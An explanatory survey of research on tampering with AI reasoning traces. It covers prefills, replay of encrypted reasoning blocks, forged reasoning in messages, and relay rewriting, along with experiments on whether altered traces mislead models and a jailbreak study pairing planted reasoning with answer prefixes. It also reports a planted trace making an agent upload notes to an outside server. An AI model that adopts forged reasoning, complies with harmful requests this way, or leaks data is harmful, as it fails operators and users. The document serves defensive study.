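# Tampered reasoning traces as an attack surface for deployed reasoning models

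## What is a reasoning trace, and how can someone tamper with it?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps, called its reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, and such models have since become the default. A trace may contain a plan, arithmetic, an interpretation of the relevant rules, or a decision about whether to refuse. When the model writes its answer, it treats the trace as its own finished work.

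Tampering is any change to what a model takes to be its own reasoning, made by someone other than the model. It requires no access to the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. Attackers can edit traces, but people also do so for ordinary reasons. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) mention two: giving a model the opening steps of a stronger model's reasoning, and removing steps that may lead to unsafe output. Researchers also edit traces to learn whether they affect answers. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted hints into the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models and counted how often an expected element then disappeared from the answer.

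To distinguish the methods, suppose an online shop uses an agent, a model that can act through software tools, to approve refunds. Its instructions allow refunds for 30 days after delivery and require it to refer later requests to a human manager. A customer requests a $900 refund for a camera delivered 70 days ago. Without tampering, the agent looks up the order, notes in its trace that 70 days is past the limit, and refers the request to the manager.

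### How the trace shapes the answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token given all the text so far. The system picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the step. Trace and answer come out of the same process, one after the other. Write *q* for the prompt, *r* for the trace and *a* for the answer. The model first draws a trace from p(r | q) and then an answer from p(a | q, r), a two-step description that Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026), in *Thought-Transfer*, also use. Over all the traces the model might have written, the probability of a given answer is

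p(a | q) = Σᵣ p(r | q) · p(a | q, r)

Someone who substitutes a trace r′ skips the first draw, from p(r | q). The answer now comes from p(a | q, r′), while the prompt and the weights stay the same. The substituted trace can be one the model was unlikely to write. Without tampering, the refund agent might misread a 70-day-old order as recent once in ten thousand attempts, but a tamperer can insert that misreading every time. Training a model to reason carefully mostly changes p(r | q), so the substitution bypasses much of its effect. The only remaining protection is any correction the model makes after reading r′.

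*LIFT* (2025), a study of how to train models whose answers depend on their reasoning, has a measure for the influence of a single step. It replaces step *i* to get a modified trace r⁽ⁱ⁾ and takes the drop in the log-probability of the original answer:

log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r⁽ⁱ⁾)

Suppose a false delivery date in the refund agent's trace cut the probability of "refer to the manager" from 0.98 to 0.10. The score would be ln(0.98/0.10), or about 2.3. A score near zero would mean that the date had little or no effect on the decision.

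The formula allows the answer to depend on the trace but doesn't guarantee that it does. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that removing the entire trace usually left the answer unchanged. Replacing it with an incorrect trace changed answers more often, even on a task where the models hardly needed a trace to do well.

### Roles and tags

The shop's instructions, the customer's message, the order record and the agent's own trace all reach the model as one continuous sequence of tokens. The software around the model inserts tags, special markers that assign each stretch of text a role. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains what the tags mean. A user tag marks outside text that needs a response and may be hostile. A tool tag marks material, such as a web page, that the model should use but never obey. A reasoning tag marks the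 model's own thinking, which it should trust and act on. The tags differ between model families. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, for example, put the trace in a channel named "analysis" (*Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face).

Roles therefore carry different levels of authority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by source. Fixed root rules come first, followed by system messages, developer messages, user messages and default guidelines. Assistant messages (the model's own) and tool messages come last and have no authority. This ranking should stop a forged assistant message from giving the model orders, but it doesn't cover facts, and a trace often influences the model by supplying them. For example, a forged line recording that the camera arrived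 12 days ago contains no instruction, but it leads the agent to apply the shop's real rule correctly to a false date. Under the *Model Spec*, the model should also not let its own earlier messages influence how it interprets higher-level principles. This helps against a forged argument about the rules but does little against a forged fact about the customer's order.

OpenAI states that the application calling the model always sets the role labels, and that developers may send "assistant" messages the assistant never generated. A label therefore records what the sender declared and doesn't prove who wrote the message.

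### Why the caller can rewrite the model's past

A model keeps no memory from one request to the next. *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (Brůna, Bridges and Ek, 2026) describes conversation with a model as an illusion that software maintains by resubmitting every earlier message with each new one. The API, the interface through which programs reach a model, is commonly stateless too, meaning that it does not store earlier messages. DeepSeek's *Multi-round Conversation* says that DeepSeek's server does not record the context of requests, so developers must send the whole history every time. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same default.

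With this arrangement, the provider doesn't have to store conversations, but the client, the program that calls the API, controls the record of what the model said. If the client changes that record before sending it back, the model has no earlier copy to compare it with. Developers do this openly, and it is often useful. Anthropic tells them that earlier assistant messages need not come from its model Claude and that they can write these messages themselves.

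The client also sends reasoning traces back to the server. In DeepSeek's API, the trace sits in its own readable field, and DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* requires the client to return that field in full on later requests that involve tools. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google give the client an encrypted reasoning block to send back on the next request. This block is an unreadable copy of the trace with a built-in check against alteration. The software that serves the model, not the model's weights, therefore determines whether a caller can see or edit the trace.

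Some providers also offer to store the conversation history on their servers, which gives the caller less text to rewrite. OpenAI's service keeps each conversation under a lasting identifier. Anthropic has a test version of a similar service, where threads expire five minutes after the last request. But the model still processes the earlier text at every turn, and OpenAI still bills for it as input.

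### Four routes into the trace

The most direct way to tamper with a trace is to write text into it, or into the start of the model's next turn. Text that a caller supplies as the start of the model's turn is called a prefill, and the model continues from it as if it had written it. A prefill in the visible answer rather than the trace is called an output prefix. Brůna, Bridges and Ek study an attacker who is an ordinary API customer and knows the service's message format but has no access to the model's weights. Where an API had no editable reasoning field, they put a fabricated reasoning section inside the output prefix and marked it with reasoning tags. Some providers now reject prefills, and some never accepted them.

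The refund customer has no access to the shop's API account, but a careless design could give them equivalent access. Suppose the shop's web page keeps the conversation in the customer's browser, and the shop's server forwards whatever the browser returns. The customer can then add an unfinished trace in which the agent has already found the order to be 12 days old. The agent continues the trace and approves the refund, and the shop loses $900.

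Encryption prevents that edit, but it does not by itself prevent replay, which means sending an unaltered reasoning block in a conversation it did not come from. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic rejected altered blocks but accepted old ones, even from a different account. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, confirmed in July 2026 that blocks worked across users and, with exceptions, across models at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. After reporting this to the providers, they could no longer carry out the same attacks.

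A replay attacker needs a usable block, typically from an account with the same provider, and a way to insert it into the target conversation. Green warned that a chat application could make this possible if it lets users insert structured data into the message stream. For example, the refund customer might set up an imaginary shop with a 90-day return period and ask the same model the camera question. The model correctly reasons that the order qualifies under that shop's policy. The customer saves the block and inserts it into the real shop's conversation, where the conclusion is false although every word of the trace is authentic.

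An attacker can also imitate the model's reasoning. Forged reasoning is text in a user message or tool result that someone has written to sound like the model's own thinking. Unlike the text or block in the previous two methods, it doesn't have to be placed where the model's reasoning belongs. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell delivered theirs in a single message or web page, without repeated attempts or access to the model's internals. It works when the model treats the text as belonging to the role it sounds like instead of the role on its label, an error they call role confusion. This is the easiest of the three methods for an attacker, who only has to send a message or publish a page that an agent will read. The refund customer could end a complaint with a few lines written like an agent's terse notes, concluding that the order qualifies. The same lines could sit on a parcel-tracking page that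 the agent consults. If the agent mistakes them for its own reasoning, the shop pays the refund even though all the tags are correct.

Traces are also stored and passed along where neither the model nor its user is watching. Applications save sessions and reload them later, and agents pass traces, summaries and results to other agents (a handoff). A dishonest employee with write access to the saved file, a compromised agent earlier in the chain, or a service that carries the traffic could corrupt the text. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies relays, intermediaries that many people place between an agent and its provider to save money or avoid regional restrictions. It found that 23 of 25 widely used interactive applications allowed such a setup. The relay decrypts each message to forward it and can replace messages in either direction. According to *The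 Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), the agent cannot tell the provider's exact response from a substitute.

That evidence is more about access than about traces. In the attack that Luo and colleagues built, the relay rewrites the command the agent is about to execute, so an attacker who controls the relay has little need to persuade the model of anything. Corrupting a trace is the better choice for an attacker who can reach stored text but not live commands, or who wants a false finding to persist into later sessions. Suppose the refund agent leaves its notes overnight for a second agent, which makes the payments. A clerk who can edit the case file changes "refer to the manager" to "the manager has approved this", and the second agent pays the refund in the morning. The clerk could just as easily make an edit that denies an honest customer a refund they are due.

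### Who attacks whom

The same technique can serve two kinds of attack. In the first, the user who sends the request also tampers with the trace, usually to get something that the provider trained the model to refuse. The user is willing, so the harm is to the provider, whose rules are broken, and to anyone the output later harms. In the second, the session's owner wants honest work, but an outsider turns the agent against them and puts at risk the files and credentials it can reach. Panfilov and colleagues distinguish attackers who exploit traces from their own sessions from those who obtain traces from other people's sessions or plant traces in them. In one demonstration of planting, a model resumed a shared research run that contained a poisoned block and uploaded the run's notes to an outside server after every update.

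The distinction determines who can defend against the attack. An operator, the business that deploys the agent, has good reason to check input from strangers. When the caller is the attacker, however, the attacker controls the operator's checks, and only the provider's can help. The word "user" can make it unclear which situation applies. In the refund case, the customer uses the chat window, but the shop holds the API account and owns the money, so for security purposes the customer is the outsider and the shop is the victim.

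### What attackers want

Some attackers want only a wrong answer, such as a false statement to an insurer that the camera is 12 days old. Others want the model to comply with a harmful request, which is the usual aim when the attacker is the user. With an agent, the more serious goal is often to hijack an action. Luo, Zhang and colleagues formally define a hijack of their relay as a case where the action that runs differs from the one the model chose, while everything the developer can inspect afterwards looks much the same. The refund paid overnight would meet that definition if the clerk's edit left no mark in the file.

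The attacker's remaining goal is to waste computation. A planted trace could make the refund agent recheck the same order repeatedly. This might never change the agent's decision, but the shop would pay for the extra reasoning because providers such as Anthropic charge for reasoning tokens as output. Security researchers class this as an attack on availability, so *TraceGuard* (2026), a proposed defence for the integrity of reasoning, leaves it out of scope.

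Studies report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal as that study defines it. The definition varies with the goal, so a 60% rate in one study does not describe the same event as a 60% rate in another. Brůna, Bridges and Ek counted a success when the model wrote a sufficiently malicious response, while Ye and colleagues, in their test on agents, counted one when the agent uploaded a secret file.

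### What falls outside tampering

Two related kinds of attack also produce bad reasoning, but in both the model writes that reasoning itself. The first uses a misleading prompt. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, padded harmful requests with long harmless puzzles and reached success rates of 94% to 100% on four models from that year. *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail* (2026) similarly considers an attacker who supplies misleading premises and decoy documents. The second kind poisons the training data. Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues altered traces in a training set, and models trained on it later produced corrupted reasoning on other subjects. In the notation above, a misleading prompt changes *q*, poisoning changes the weights, and tampering replaces *r*. Forged reasoning is the form of tampering closest to a misleading prompt, since it arrives as part of the prompt.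 It counts as tampering because the model adopts a conclusion as one it has already reached, whereas a puzzle or a decoy leaves the model to reach the conclusion itself.

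## How much does an altered trace change the answer?

A reasoning model asked for 47 × 86 might write a trace of three lines: 47 × 80 = 3,760, then 47 × 6 = 282, then 3,760 + 282 = 4,042. Suppose someone changes only one digit of the trace, so that the last line reads 3,760 + 282 = 4,142. The model can add the two numbers again and correctly answer 4,042, or it can treat 4,142 as a result it has already worked out and report that.

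An earlier edit can lead to the same wrong answer. If the first line reads 47 × 80 = 3,860 and the trace breaks off before the addition, a model that adds correctly will get 4,142. Checking the addition no longer reveals the error, because the addition is correct, so the model has to recompute 47 × 80.

Researchers have tried both kinds of edit on tasks with known answers, mostly in mathematics, and their results look contradictory. In some experiments, changing one digit misled a reasoning model every time, while in others, models recovered from nearly every edit.

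### Changing the result and leaving the steps

In *Process or Result?* (March 2025), Cui, Hooi and colleagues tested edits to the end of a reasoning trace. They had DeepSeek-R1 solve a problem correctly, then changed digits in the results at the end of its calculations. They gave the problem and the altered trace to five models: DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao. The prompt included the trace and introduced it as the model's previous thought. The researchers counted a case only if the model could solve the problem unaided.

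One test asked for 38,697,082 × 4,133,991. After one digit of the 15-digit product was changed in its reasoning trace, DeepSeek-R1 wrote out new partial products and made no errors until the last addition, where its total was exactly one million too high and matched the altered figure.

The study scores each answer with a "compromising rate". If *t* is the number of altered digits and *c* the number of them that reappear in the answer, the rate is

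t / (2t − c)

The scale normally runs from 0.5, when no altered digit reappears, to 1, when all of them do, so 0.5 means full resistance. For word problems, the researchers altered one digit in each trace and averaged the rates:

| Model | No warning | Hint of possible errors | Told to ignore errors | Told to ignore errors, plus output prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
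| o3-mini | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Kimi k1.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| o1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Doubao | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

With one altered digit per problem, an average of 0.67 means the model adopted the wrong digit in a third of its answers, and 0.83 means it did so in two-thirds. Without a warning, three of the five models adopted the wrong digit every time.

The last three columns show results with the self-correction prompts. Hinting that the trace might contain errors and stating plainly that it did each helped DeepSeek-R1 somewhat, left Kimi k1.5 and Doubao unchanged, and made o3-mini worse. The third method, an output prefix that forced the model to reconsider, made all three models that could use it fully resistant. It worked less well on long arithmetic, where DeepSeek-R1 sometimes avoided the planted number but made a new mistake, such as leaving out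 the last addition. The two stronger prompts also assume that someone already knows the trace is wrong.

These rates come from only six word problems. DeepSeek-R1 stopped without answering three of them, so its unwarned score is based on the other three. Tampering may not have caused the stoppages, since Cui and colleagues could also cause them by sending the model its own unaltered trace.

The researchers also altered one to six digits in long additions and multiplications. Models generally resisted better when more digits were wrong. On one word problem, a model rejected the supplied total after finding that its own differed by $3,000. Models that adopted a wrong result had usually done little checking, and some spent over 60% less time reasoning than on the untouched problem.

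To compare the effect of endings with that of structure, Cui and colleagues took traces with altered endings and also deleted the self-reflection, deleted the self-verification, or inserted irrelevant steps about angles. All three changes made models less likely to adopt the wrong result, and deleting self-reflection helped most. This may be because a trace with visible gaps looks less like finished work. Cui and colleagues say the result partly conflicts with earlier research in which the structure of a trace mattered more than its content. But that research concerned what models learn from traces during training, so both findings can hold. A later audit of automatic graders, *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), also treats it as known that models reading a chain of reasoning tend to follow its stated final answer, especially small models.

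### Planting the error in an earlier step

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Reasoning Disruption Attack of LLMs*, placed errors earlier. Their attack, SEED, assumes a dishonest platform between the user and the model. The platform sends the model the user's question and the opening steps of a solution. The model writes the rest, and the platform shows the user both parts as a single solution.

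SEED has two versions. One changes a few digits or words in the last supplied step, such as turning 47 × 80 = 3,760 into 47 × 80 = 3,860. In the other, a helper model writes a slightly different question, and the platform supplies the opening steps of the solution to that question. For 47 × 86, the helper might solve 47 × 96 and pass on the line 47 × 90 = 4,230. That line is correct but belongs to a different question from the user's, like the replayed trace from the imaginary shop with a 90-day return period. This version also puts the wrong final answer before the steps.

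The targets were Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o, none of them a reasoning model. The team sampled 500 questions from each of four datasets and counted how many originally correct answers became wrong. The figures below are for prompts without worked examples:

| Model | School maths, altered step | School maths, altered question | Common sense, altered step | Common sense, altered question |
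|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17% | 19% | 8% | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24% | 42% | 10% | 38% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28% | 43% | 22% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 80% | 25% | 77% |

The altered question did more damage than the single false step in every row. A single false step conflicts with the steps around it, but steps from a neighbouring question are consistent with one another, so the model has to compare them with the original question to find the fault.

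Peng and colleagues normally supplied about 60% of a solution. Supplying much less weakened the attack, because the model did more of its own reasoning. Supplying much more sometimes weakened it too, notably for GPT-4o and Qwen on competition mathematics. They hypothesize that a long run of supplied steps led these models to review the work instead of continuing it. Prompts that asked the model to review its own work lowered the attack success rate by no more than 10%.

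### Recovery, doubt and longer traces

The largest of these experiments found much better recovery. In February 2026, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, let nine open-weight reasoning models solve problems in mathematics, science and logic. They cut each trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, altered the text before the cut, and had the same model continue from there. They used seven edits:

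- Two kept the reasoning correct: a valid next step from another model, and a paraphrase of the whole trace so far.
- Two added noise: random characters, and a paragraph from Wikipedia.
- Three were misleading: a wrong next step, an invented mathematical fact, and the opening of a trace on an unrelated topic.

The researchers generated eight continuations of each altered trace and counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five reached the right answer. Most models had near-perfect scores on most edits. Larger models generally did better, and early edits did more harm than late ones.

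The gap between smaller and larger models widened when the team planted several wrong steps in a model's reasoning about a logic problem, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. As the number of wrong steps rose from one to five, the accuracy of the smallest model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, fell from 63% to 46%. The accuracy of QwQ-32B, which has about twenty times as many parameters, fell from 99.8% to 99.1%. QwQ-32B also recovered about as well from altered traces begun by a weaker model as from its own.

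These scores may overstate how well models would recover elsewhere. The team kept only problems that every model had solved unaided, and the prompt contained everything needed to solve them again. The refund agent would have to look up the order again to correct a false delivery date, because it could not do so by reasoning alone.

Recovery usually began with an expression of doubt. When the team inserted a false rule about multiplying by nine, a 14-billion-parameter model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem. von Recum and colleagues used a classifier to mark expressions of doubt in the 20 sentences after each edit. In untouched traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. That share rose sharply after noise or misleading text, then returned to normal within about five sentences. The share was slightly higher in traces that ended correctly, which is consistent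 with doubt helping recovery but doesn't show that it causes it.

To test this more directly, the team added the word "Wait" after each edit in the logic problems. Robustness rose by 20.5 percentage points on average when the edit was an unrelated opening inserted 10% of the way through the trace. When the edit was a wrong step, the gain was below one point at every position, because many models already recovered from wrong steps without prompting and had little room to improve.

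Of the seven edits, paraphrasing reduced accuracy most consistently, even though it introduced no deliberate error. It removed hesitations and self-checks, leaving doubt in only about 7% of sentences. The models then continued in the same assured style, expressing doubt in about 8% of their sentences. In one comparison, paraphrasing early in the trace made most models' traces about 60% shorter. The paper concludes that models that stop doubting also stop checking, and so finish too soon.

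The loss of doubt may be only part of the explanation. The paraphrase changed everything before the cut, while the other edits changed only one step. It also occasionally lost content. GPT-5.1, acting as judge, rated 93% of the mathematical paraphrases as equivalent to the originals. Adding "Wait" recovered at most three points on the logic problems. Even so, an attacker can do some damage without writing anything false, and software that only tidies a trace could do the same by accident.

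An edit can also make a model reason for much longer before it reaches a correct answer. The Wikipedia paragraph made traces 218% to 239% longer on average, depending on its position and not counting the inserted text. Two models whose traces grew by more than 600% raise that average, and the median model's traces grew by 158%. A wrong step added only 16% at the median. An attacker who wants to waste computation would therefore do better to insert irrelevant text than a wrong step, and a check on the final answer alone would miss the extra computation.

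### Which errors do the most damage?

In March 2026, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, compared five kinds of fault on 13 models. They gave each model a school maths problem with the first part of a solution, once correct and once altered, and asked it to finish. There were 100 problems for each kind of fault. Losses are in percentage points of accuracy:

| Change to the partial solution | Average loss | Largest loss | Loss for GPT-5.2 |
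|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic error | 18 | 58 (Ministral 3B) | 7 |
| Changed units, such as minutes to seconds | 9 | 33 (Ministral 3B) | 8 |
| False claim credited to the problem's author | 3 | 17 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0 |
| Missing steps | 2 | 15 (Ministral 3B) | 0 |
| Irrelevant additions | under 1 | 6 (Ministral 3B) | 0 |

Arithmetic errors in the reasoning trace cut Ministral 3B's accuracy from 80% to 22% and Gemma 3 4B's from 95% to 39%. The often-quoted loss of 50–60 percentage points comes from these two models, the smallest tested. Llama 3.1 8B lost 35 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash lost no accuracy.

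GPT-4o-mini, which lost 25 points, carried an error forward on one problem. The partial solution gave 42 + 14 as 54 instead of 56. The problem required halving the total, and the model correctly halved the wrong number to get 27. On a different problem, Gemini 3 Flash called the planted error a typo and recalculated. Mistral Large said it would correct any mistakes, then used the right figure without identifying the wrong one. A correct final answer therefore doesn't show whether a model detected the change.

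The figures for changed units are less reliable because many questions don't state which unit to use, so a model that answers in seconds may not be wrong. The estimates of how resistance grows with size are also rough, because the sizes of the closed models are guesses. GPT-5.2 lost more accuracy under arithmetic errors than Claude Haiku 4.5, although the authors placed GPT-5.2 in the largest size class and Haiku in a smaller one. A few problems out of 100 could account for the difference.

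### Removing the trace altogether

A tamperer can also leave the trace empty by inserting the markers that open and close it with nothing between them. The model may then proceed as if it had finished thinking. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues tested this on seven open-weight models in *To Think or Not to Think*, a 2025 workshop paper, by changing the template that formats the conversation. On problems from AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, the models skipped their reasoning 90% to 100% of the time.

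The number of tokens and the share of correct answers both fell by around 80% relative to normal, so a model that normally got 50% of answers correct would get about 10%. In the paper's simplest example, a model counted three "r"s in "strawberry" after reasoning for over 300 tokens, but only two when its trace was empty.

The loss of accuracy depends on how much the task needs the trace. The paper also describes an attack that adds an optimised string of text to the prompt to make the model skip its own reasoning. This isn't tampering as defined here, but it has the same effect. Accuracy fell by a relative 27% to 59% on MATH-500, a broader set of mathematics problems, and by 58% to 100% on AIME. These results are compatible with *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, in which removing the trace usually left the answer unchanged, since a model may not need a trace for an easy question.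 Zhu and colleagues also use the weakness to save computation, by ending the trace early once a monitor classifies further reasoning as unnecessary.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement may come from where the altered text appears. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the model's own turn or in the user's message, and defined a "blind spot" as

1 − P(correct | error in the model's turn) / P(correct | error in the user's message)

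A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when an error appears in its own turn instead of the user's message. For example, a model that reached the right answer 80% of the time with the error in the user's message, but 28% of the time with it in its own turn, would have a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. These models could often correct the error when it was in the user's message, but mostly failed to when it was in their own turn. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

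On that evidence, an edit inside a model's own trace should do more harm than the same text quoted in a prompt. Yet the models tested by von Recum and colleagues usually recovered from edits inside their own traces, while several of those tested by Cui and colleagues adopted errors from quoted ones. Training explains part of this difference. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in training data and found none in the typical example of ordinary instruction data, but between 30 and 170 in the typical example from two large collections of text from reasoning models. Training on such text gives a model far more examples of interrupted reasoning. The quoted traces were also labelled as the model's own earlier thought, so quoting them did little to make them look like someone else's work.

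The two experiments also left the models with different amounts of work. Cui and colleagues supplied a finished trace containing a result that the model could simply confirm. von Recum and colleagues removed everything after the edit, so the model had to continue the reasoning and might come across the inconsistency. An empty trace with its closing marker in place removes that opportunity.

This also helps explain why changed endings can be so effective even though early edits did more harm in the larger study. A late edit to an unfinished trace follows a lot of correct work that the model can return to. An edit to the final result leaves no later step that might expose the error. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for position. It cut failed traces from Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, at ten points and let the model continue. In the traces it shows, the model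 often succeeded from early cuts and rarely from late ones. But these were the model's own mistakes, and later cuts kept more of the failed reasoning. The amount of correct or incorrect work before the cut may therefore matter more than the cut's position alone.

Models struggle most when someone else has written the start of their trace. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed irrelevant or incorrect reasoning at the very start of the trace. Most of the models could tell, when asked directly, that a passage addressed a different question, but they tended to continue from the same passage when it opened their own trace, and accuracy fell sharply. The large gain from "Wait" after early unrelated text in the February 2026 study suggests the same weakness, although Yang's team got little benefit from a similar phrase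 when the irrelevant text was short.

Their results also show that larger models are not always safer. When given only the first tenth of an irrelevant trace, larger models did worse than smaller ones in three model families. Larger models seem better at checking calculations, but they may also be better at continuing whatever text they are given. Recovery also depends on the task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that reasoning models recovered from their own errors two to three times as often as ordinary models on tasks that reward step-by-step work. Ordinary models recovered better on a test that relied more on recognising patterns.

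The newest models in these editing experiments, such as GPT-5.2, date from late 2025, and they received altered text only as a partial solution to complete. Napa and colleagues point out that the APIs of proprietary frontier models don't accept a prefilled trace, so outside researchers can't repeat the more direct tests on them.

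## Can reasoning planted through an API make a model comply with requests it would refuse?

In the experiments above, the models did not refuse the task, but altered traces made some of them do it badly. Planted reasoning can also jailbreak a model, which means getting it to do something its safety training taught it to refuse, such as writing a phishing email. The attacker, typically the API customer, first needs an endpoint (an address that programs send requests to) that treats the caller's text as the model's own.

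### Which APIs accept the caller's text as the model's own?

A caller can look for a prefill that the model will continue as its answer, or for a reasoning field that the caller can edit. Brůna and colleagues surveyed both in 2026, along with the providers' default safety filters:

| Endpoint | Continues a prefilled answer? | Editable reasoning field? | Safety filter on by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
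| Gemini 3, Google's native endpoint | No | No | No |
| Gemini 3, Google's OpenAI-compatible endpoint | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek V4, beta endpoint | Yes | Yes | Undocumented |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, both main endpoints | No | No | – |

Only DeepSeek offered both openings. OpenAI's endpoints start a fresh answer whatever the caller supplies.

Google's two rows differ because Google stopped accepting prefills for Gemini 3 at its native endpoint but not at its compatibility endpoint, which accepts requests written in OpenAI's format. Google's *OpenAI compatibility* shows that a developer can keep using OpenAI's software library and reach Gemini by changing the address and the access key. A caller whose prefill failed at the native endpoint could therefore send it to the compatibility endpoint.

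Google went further in July 2026, announcing that a request ending with a model turn would return an error on Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and every later Gemini model. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* says the rule also applies to that model, released in October. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* describes the error for the Interactions and GenerateContent APIs, Google's own formats. The July announcement doesn't mention the OpenAI-compatible endpoint, which still serves Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a developer who relies on the ban should send that endpoint a test request.

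Anthropic has ended prefills one model at a time. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and older models accept them, while Sonnet 4.6, 5 and 5.5 return an error. Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 also reject them. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) add Haiku 5.5, launched on October 7, to the models that reject prefills, and give November 30 as the retirement date for Sonnet 4.5.

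These bans also remove a feature that honest developers used. Anthropic used to recommend prefills for skipping introductions and forcing an answer into a fixed format. Google and Anthropic now direct developers to system instructions and structured outputs, a setting that makes the answer follow a given format. To resume an interrupted answer, Anthropic suggests quoting the unfinished text in the user's message. Tsui's results suggest quoting it there may also make errors in the text easier to correct.

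A ban on prefills covers only the last turn, and Anthropic still lets callers write earlier, completed assistant turns. Callers can't write Claude's reasoning blocks, because the API verifies that Claude produced them, according to AWS's *Thinking encryption*. Brůna and colleagues list other ways to make an answer begin as a prefill would: a system prompt that dictates the answer's form, a series of examples that sets a pattern, or an API setting that raises the probability of chosen tokens. They conclude that closing one API feature is necessary but not sufficient.

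Restrictions at an endpoint don't apply to someone who runs the model on their own hardware. DeepSeek V4 Flash has open weights, so anyone with enough computing power can download and host it. The host controls the software that inserts the role tags, so they can write any reasoning trace and any opening to the answer. A business that hosts an open-weight model for customers can refuse their prefills, but it has to build that check itself.

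### Separating the reasoning from the prefix

Two earlier attacks, ChatBug and OPRA, had already shown that a prefilled answer could jailbreak models without reasoning training. Brůna and colleagues wanted to know what planted reasoning adds. In their September 2026 study, they took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, and sent each one with three kinds of answer prefix:

- no prefix;
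- a fixed prefix, which was the same unfinished phrase of agreement every time;
- a tailored prefix, which was an unfinished phrase of agreement that also restated the request.

They tested each kind with and without planted reasoning, which made six conditions. Running these on Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025), Gemini 3 Flash Preview (December 2025) and DeepSeek V4 Flash (April 2026) gave 1,800 test cases.

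An open model without safety restrictions wrote the planted reasoning, a first-person plan for carrying out each request. The researchers ended every plan with the same sentence to discourage the target model from reasoning further. For DeepSeek, they put the plan in the API's reasoning field. For Gemini and Claude, they put it at the start of the answer, between imitation reasoning tags.

DeepSeek V4 Flash also acted as the judge. It read only the newly generated text and rated it a hit, a partial hit or a miss. A hit was a sufficiently malicious response, even if the model broke off afterwards. A partial hit contained more than one sentence of malicious content before the model stopped. The attack success rate counts only hits:

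| Model | Planted reasoning | No prefix | Fixed prefix | Tailored prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Absent | 1% | 78% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Present | 1% | 99% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Absent | 0% | 19% | 56% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Present | 0% | 65% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Absent | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Present | 0% | 1% | 0% |

Each rate is based on 100 responses, except that Gemini returned 99 usable responses with the fixed prefix alone and 97 with both the fixed prefix and planted reasoning.

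Planted reasoning did almost nothing on its own. With a prefix, it made a large difference to two of the three models. If the two ingredients simply added up, DeepSeek's rate with both should have been 19%, since the fixed prefix alone raised it by 19 percentage points and the reasoning alone by none. The actual rate was 65%. The gap between the actual and the expected rate measures how far the ingredients interact:

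interaction = both − prefix only − reasoning only + neither

For the fixed prefix, this gives 65 − 19 − 0 + 0 = 46 points for DeepSeek and 99 − 78 − 1 + 1 = 21 points for Gemini. For the tailored prefix, it gives 20 points for DeepSeek and 14 for Gemini. The fixed prefix alone left Gemini only 22 points to gain, and adding the reasoning gained 21 of them, so Gemini's smaller figures don't mean that the reasoning had less effect on it.

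Rates near zero can also hide a small effect. With the fixed prefix, planted reasoning multiplied DeepSeek's odds of complying by about eight, from 19:81 to 65:35. If it did the same without a prefix, a model that normally complied once in a thousand attempts would comply about eight times in a thousand, and a test with 100 requests could easily miss the change. For Gemini, the same calculation predicts a success rate of about 22% for planted reasoning alone, but the observed rate was 1%. On this measure, the evidence that the prefix and planted reasoning interact is therefore stronger for Gemini, although its 1% baseline reflects compliance with a single request.

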